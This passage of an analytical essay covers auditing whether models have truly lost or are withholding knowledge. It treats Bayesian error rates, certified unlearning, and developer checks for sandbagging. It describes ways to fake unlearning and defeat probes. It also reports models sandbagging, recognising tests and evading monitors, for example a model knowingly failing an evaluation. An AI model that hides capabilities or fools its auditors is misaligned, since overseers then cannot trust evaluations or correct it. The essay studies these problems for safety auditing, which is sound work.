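| CIT in Israeli police cases, skin conductance only (Ben-Shakhar) | A suspect | 58% | 98% | – |
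| CIT in Israeli police cases, with breathing (Ben-Shakhar) | A suspect | 80% | 95% | – |
| CIT in Japanese police cases, single measures (Matsuda and colleagues) | A question | 26–53% | – | – |
| Forced choice (Ashkenazi and colleagues) | A person | 31% | 97%, calculated | 0.63 |
| Forced choice and CIT together (*How to detect concealed crime knowledge*) | A person | – | – | 0.91 |
| **Models** | | | | |
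| Right answers (Kaleem) | A fact | – | – | 0.51–0.58 |
| Linear probe on the last layer (Kaleem) | A fact | – | – | 0.81–0.89 |
| Logit lens (Kaleem) | A fact | – | – | 0.88–1.00 |
| Relearning gain (Kaleem) | A fact | – | – | 0.65–0.80 |
| Unusually low probability of the right answer (Kaleem) | A fact | – | – | 0.83–0.90 |
| Divergence score (*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*) | A question | – | – | 0.72–0.89 |
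| Screen, knowledge in plain view (Yang and Yeung) | A model | 100% | 98% | – |
| Screen, answers penalised (Yang and Yeung) | A model | 38% | 98% | – |
| Blind audit without training (Taylor and colleagues) | A model | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Blind audit with training (Taylor and colleagues) | A model | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | – |

Kaleem's figures are for single facts, while most of the human figures are for a whole examination, which makes the tests on models look weaker than they are. If 48 facts varied independently, averaging the scores from a test with an AUROC of 0.65 on each fact would separate two models with an AUROC above 0.99. The facts do not vary independently, because retraining can shift many of them at once. Nobody has tested enough models to measure the true figure. The figure for low probabilities is one minus the AUROC reported earlier, because a low score is the warning sign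 in that test.

The rows also define the ignorant group differently. Celniak and colleagues tested people who knew nothing about the theft, while the 97% for forced choice is calculated for test-takers who guess. Yang and Yeung used models trained without the facts, and Dingeto used questions that the same model could not answer. Celniak and colleagues' rates also exclude the five people whom the examiner suspected of trying to manipulate the test. With 17 people left in each group, a rate of 88% is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 99%.

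Finally, the tests were meant to detect different things. Kaleem's models had suppressed knowledge, Dingeto's were concealing it, and those in the blind audit were hiding abilities. The police cases have no real counterpart among the models, because researchers trained or altered every model in the table for the purpose.

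## What a negative result can establish

Examiners who test suspects mainly want to avoid accusing an innocent person, so they choose cut-offs that people without the knowledge rarely reach and accept that some culprits will pass. Someone who claims that a model lacks hazardous knowledge needs a test that rarely misses such knowledge, even if it raises more false alarms. A false alarm leads to further investigation, but a miss could lead to the release of a model that still has the knowledge.

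### Positive and negative results

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the odds that the knowledge is present:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of this result with the knowledge ÷ chance of it without)

Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that a suspect has the knowledge. In the Israeli police study that recorded only skin conductance, 58% of the suspects with the knowledge and 2% of those without it tested positive. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that a suspect has the knowledge by 29, which raises the probability from 50% to 97%. A negative result multiplies the odds by 42/98, or 0.43, which lowers the probability only to 30%. With the error rates of the study that also recorded breathing, the probability is 94% after a positive result and 17% after a negative one.

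The auditor's estimate before the test matters too. Fine-tuning has recovered knowledge after most of the unlearning methods researchers have tried it on, so an auditor might begin 90% sure that an unlearned model still holds the facts. A negative result would then lower that to 79% or 65%, depending on which study's error rates apply. If the developer filtered the subject out of the model's training text, the auditor might begin at 10%, and the same result would lower that to 5% or 2%.

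An auditor can make negative results more informative by lowering the cut-off. Take the six-question concealed information test from earlier, in which a knowledgeable person responds most strongly to the true item 60% of the time and an ignorant one 20% of the time. Starting from even odds, the chance that the person has the knowledge becomes:

| Strongest responses required, out of six | After a positive result | After a negative result |
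|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 6% |
| 3 | 89% | 17% |
| 4 | 97% | 32% |
| 5 | 99% | 43% |

No court should accept a cut-off of two, because it would flag 34% of people who lack the knowledge. A developer screening models could use it if a positive result only led to more tests.

These calculations depend on the screen's miss rate, which an auditor seldom knows. Yang and Yeung's screen detected the knowledge in all 45 models that clearly had it, but missed it in 28 of them after a fixed penalty made the answers less probable. At the second miss rate, a model that passes still has a 39% chance of holding the knowledge. The two rates differ only because of how the knowledge was hidden, which an auditor cannot see.

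### When every attempt fails

Auditors often report that they tried many times to recover some knowledge and never succeeded. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the failures leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Ten failures with no successes are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, a hundred with up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%.

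That is a limit on how often further attempts of the same kind would succeed, but it is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because attackers can make many attempts too. If *p* were at the limit, an attacker who repeated all of the auditor's attempts, even a thousand of them, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts on one model are also rarely independent, because whatever makes one prompt fail may make them all fail. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all unlearned models still hold the facts. In half of those, something blocks every prompt the auditor might write. In the rest, each prompt works 5% of the time. After ten failures, the chance that the model holds the facts has fallen from 50% to 44%. After 100, it is just under 34%. More prompts cannot bring it below 33%, because some models hold the facts but block every prompt.

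The limit is easier to defend when *n* counts separately trained models, because it then describes how often a test or an unlearning method fails. Detecting the knowledge in all 45 of 45 models that have it would put the upper limit on the true miss rate at 6%. But Yang and Yeung trained nine models five times each, so their 45 cases were not fully independent.

### Combining tests

If two tests make their mistakes independently, their effects on the odds multiply. Two negative results at the skin-conductance error rates would reduce an even chance to 16%, and four would reduce it to 3%. An auditor who counted any positive result as a sign of knowledge would also get more false alarms, about 8% with four tests. If the tests all miss the same cases, four negative results reduce the chance only to 30%, the same as one.

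A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. At the same error rates, one positive and two negative results together leave an 84% chance that the knowledge is there. If a probe finds nothing but fine-tuning brings the facts back, as Kaleem found after RMU, an auditor should not give the two results equal weight.

Tests that rely on the same evidence are likely to share a blind spot. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) exploited such a blind spot to deceive tests of image classifiers. To fake the removal of a whole class of pictures, they retrained only the model's final classification step, which confused its predictions for that class but left everything before that step unchanged. To fake the removal of individual pictures, they had the system recognise those pictures and return predictions it had made for similar ones it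 was never trained on.

They then submitted these models to three checks of their output. One measured accuracy, one tested for signs that the model had trained on a picture, and one compared predictions before and after the supposed unlearning. Each check accepted between 94% and 99.6% of the deceptive submissions. At least 90% must therefore have passed all three, so running the checks together would have added little.

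Zhou and colleagues' alternative compares activations in the original and unlearned models. It measures which units are active, how far the activations have moved, which other pictures have the most similar activations, and how well a picture still fits among others of its kind. To allow for general changes in the model, it makes the same measurements on pictures the model was meant to keep. The best single measure was right 91.6% of the time for whole classes and 84.8% for individual pictures. Using all four together raised these figures to 99.1% and 95.7%.

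Accepting a model when at least two of the four measures showed a clear change worked better than requiring a change in only one or in all four.

A pass on this test does not mean the information is gone. Zhou and colleagues counted a pass as correct after any genuine unlearning procedure, including SCRUB, which *Erased, but Not Gone* found to leave traces. When they removed only three quarters of the target pictures, the test still accepted 84% of the models meant to forget whole classes and 65% of those meant to forget individual pictures. A pass is good evidence that someone changed the inside of the model in the right place, which the output checks could not provide.

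For language models, combining a prompt, a probe and a fine-tuning test makes more sense than combining three kinds of prompt, because the different tests draw on different evidence. Nobody has measured how often these three tests all miss the same knowledge.

### Who might be hiding the knowledge

A developer honestly checking its own work can use every kind of test, because it has the weights, the training data and earlier versions of the model, and can build small models whose knowledge it controls. It can still be misled by weak tests, software errors and its own selection of results. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of the models that keep the knowledge. A developer that tries 20 versions that all keep it has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and may well release that one. It therefore needs to check the chosen version with another test that it didn't use to choose it.

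A negative result establishes less if the developer might have tuned the model to pass. The developer can train against any test it knows in advance. Output scores are the easiest to fake, but training can defeat probes too. The split-facts test is harder to defeat because the auditor can choose which facts to train on, how to word them and which settings to use, but some developers will have trained their models to resist fine-tuning. An outside auditor therefore needs the weights, unpublished questions and some assurance that the model under test is the one customers will get. Zhou and colleagues' method assumes that the system accurately reports the submitted model's activations, and it cannot check which model the provider later deploys.

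Training records do not prove that a model was never trained on the disputed data either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites a theorem about forging such records. Training proceeds in small batches, and under the theorem's assumptions a different set of data can produce exactly the same sequence of changes to the weights. A developer that used the disputed data could then present a record showing that it had not. The theorem proves that such forgeries exist, but not that one would be easy to find for a large language model.

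A model that itself withholds what it knows cannot choose its own weights, but it may recognise a test and answer differently. Prompting the model and reading the reasoning it writes before answering then provide much weaker evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's blind audit, training on correct answers worked best, provided the auditors trained on the right task. Probes also still provide some evidence if the auditor can fit them to an earlier version of the model, or to questions it has no reason to get wrong.

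### Certificates and what an audit can show

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee in place of a test result. Let *U* be the model after unlearning and *R* a model retrained without the forget set. Both are partly random, because training is. The method is *(ε, δ)-certified* if, for every possible set *T* of models,

P(*U* is in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(*R* is in *T*) + *δ*

and the same holds with *U* and *R* swapped. Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* are better, and zero for both would mean exact unlearning.

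*T* might be the set of models in which a particular test reports leftover knowledge. If the test reports it in 2% of retrained models and *δ* is zero, it will report it in at most 2.2% of unlearned models when *ε* is 0.1, and at most 5.4% when *ε* is 1. When *ε* is 5, the limit is over 99%, so it rules out almost nothing. By Bayes' rule, a test result can multiply the odds that a model came from unlearning rather than retraining by at most e^ε. This holds for every possible test, including those nobody has invented, so a certificate with a small *ε* establishes more than any number of failed attempts to recover knowledge.

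But the proof holds only if its assumptions do. Most certified methods assume a *convex* loss, one shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Only a few recent methods work without this assumption.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, found a way to test such guarantees by experiment. They divide the data that might need forgetting into batches, train a model on a random half of them, and apply the unlearning method to that half. An auditor then looks at the resulting model and guesses which batches it had seen, and may skip batches it is unsure about. If the model were indistinguishable from a retrained one, about half the guesses would be right. From the number of correct guesses over many repetitions, they calculate a value that *ε* must exceed, at 95% confidence. For a small image classifier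 and a small model of Shakespeare's text, the values were:

| Unlearning method | Pictures | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 4.2 |

The image classifier results are for a randomly chosen forget set. The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would differ without the forgotten data. It has a certificate for convex losses, but the image classifier's loss is not convex, and the method did worse than every method without a certificate.

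An audit of this kind gives only a lower bound on *ε*, so it can refute a certificate but cannot confirm one. The result for model clipping stayed near zero even when the certified *ε* was 100,000, which is too loose to mean anything in practice. Either the method works far better than has been proved, or the audit is too weak to show that it doesn't. To find out, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested simple convex problems, where the audit should come closer to the certified value. In the more favourable of two, it gave about 11 for a method certified at 100. The result of 0.2 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare is equally hard to interpret.

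The audit assumes that *δ* is zero, and it takes a lot of compute. Even the version that needs less compute took 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each method, which is infeasible for a leading language model.

### What should count as removal

Deeb and Roger's standard is that the weights should contain no information about the fact. The case for it is strongest when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model, so blocking an answer offers little protection. In practice, researchers can show that a model fails this standard, but not that it meets it.

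Using the retrained model as the standard gives researchers something to compare with. It also suits a person who wants their data to have no influence on a model. A developer can sometimes meet this standard exactly without retraining everything. Xue and colleagues describe a scheme called SISA, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. To remove one document, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. With ten equal parts, that takes about a tenth of the work. But knowledge about viruses would be spread across all ten parts, so removing it would mean retraining every model.

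The two standards give different results when a model can infer a fact from the text that remains in its training data. A model retrained on only that text meets the retraining standard perfectly, although its weights still contain the information.

Alkhatib and colleagues reject both in favour of controlling what a model produces. They argue that people should prefer a model that trained on their data but comes with a guarantee not to reveal private information about them over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such information. As evidence that retraining is unreliable, they cite an image generator that was trained only on openly licensed pictures but still draws SpongeBob SquarePants, a case like Bogen and colleagues' Spiderman. They also retrained an image classifier without some of its training pictures. Its accuracy on those pictures fell from 84% to 33%, but when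 it could list several plausible labels, the list contained the right one almost as often as before.

Their definition requires a model's output to be acceptable at least 1 − *α* of the time on material it should keep, and to fail the same standard at least *β* of the time on material it should forget. With *α* at 5% and *β* at 99%, a model would have to answer at least 95% of ordinary questions correctly and at most 1% of questions on the forgotten material. An auditor could support the 1% limit at 95% confidence with about 300 randomly chosen questions on that material, if the model answered none of them correctly.

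One of their objections to the retraining standard is weaker than they suggest. They point out that small changes to a model's weights can change its behaviour a great deal. When they flipped the signs of some weights in five image classifiers, a change of at most 2% of the weights' overall size, accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. But an (*ε*, *δ*) certificate limits how much the probability of producing a model in any given set, such as all models that reveal a particular secret, can differ between unlearning and retraining. It does not guarantee that the weights are numerically close. If *ε* is 0.1, *δ* is zero and 1% of retrained models would reveal the secret, at most 1.1% of unlearned ones would. Their objection applies to methods that aim only for similar weights, and to certificates with a large *ε*.

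Alkhatib and colleagues accept that data-protection law mostly covers how companies use data, not what models produce. They also accept that guarantees about outputs usually assume the test questions resemble those people will ask, and that this assumption fails when an attacker chooses the questions. They think statistical methods for handling shifts in data can address this problem, and they recommend separate work on what attackers can extract from the weights.

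When users can only send questions to a model, a limit on its outputs may be the most useful promise a developer can make. But a model could meet that limit either because it has lost the knowledge or because it is hiding it. The difference matters if someone can fine-tune the model, or if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

### How developers check for withheld capability

Developers of the leading models look for sandbagging before release, mostly by reading transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes one such check. Anthropic randomly sampled 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: 500 from a version without safeguards answering chemical and biological questions, and 300 from Mythos 5.1 on cybersecurity tasks. A grader model scored each transcript, and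 none got more than 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging. One scored above 2 for strange behaviour, because the model's reply had broken down into gibberish.

Anthropic described the audit as lightweight and concluded that it generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. By the 3/*n* rule, the grader would flag at most about 0.4% of transcripts like those audited. Sandbagging could still occur in up to 0.75% of transcripts if the grader catches half of the cases, or in up to 37% if it catches one in a hundred. Anthropic does not give a detection rate alongside these results, but it could estimate one by mixing in transcripts from a model trained to sandbag.

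The choice of transcripts also limits the conclusion. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The 500 transcripts came from tests of the first ability, which the model had already shown. Sandbagging would do more harm in tests of the second, where a low score supports the decision to release the model.

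Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessment by hiding its intentions or capabilities. It also considers a model that misbehaves too rarely for testers to see. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 conversations on average, a sample of 800 would have a 92% chance of missing it, but it would happen about 100 times in a million conversations with users.

An earlier check, on Claude Opus 4.6, used 1,000 transcripts, some from partly trained versions of the model, which helps if sandbagging appears only late in training. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* objects that the method relies on a model admitting in its visible reasoning that it is holding back. It interprets Anthropic's position as being that a model might sometimes sandbag without writing about it, but probably wouldn't every time.

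According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, the model can underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers push it to evade their monitors. It is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI concluded that the model had become harder to monitor. The experiment does not show that Astra sandbags when nobody asks it to. But if a sandbagging model and an honest one are equally likely to pass a check, then by Bayes' rule a pass should not change our estimate of the probability that a model is sandbagging.

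Reading activations might catch what the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to describe Mythos 5.1's activations, then had an investigator model look for differences between those descriptions and what Mythos 5.1 wrote. In some cases the descriptions suggested that Mythos 5.1 believed its surroundings were fake and knowingly failed the evaluation. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they cannot show how common withholding is. The descriptions also call for caution because Lek and colleagues found that most claims in such descriptions have no support in the text.

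When a model recognises tests, any sample of test transcripts is less representative of its ordinary behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (November 2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A grader found that in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, it internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot tell how far a clean test result applies to the model in ordinary use.
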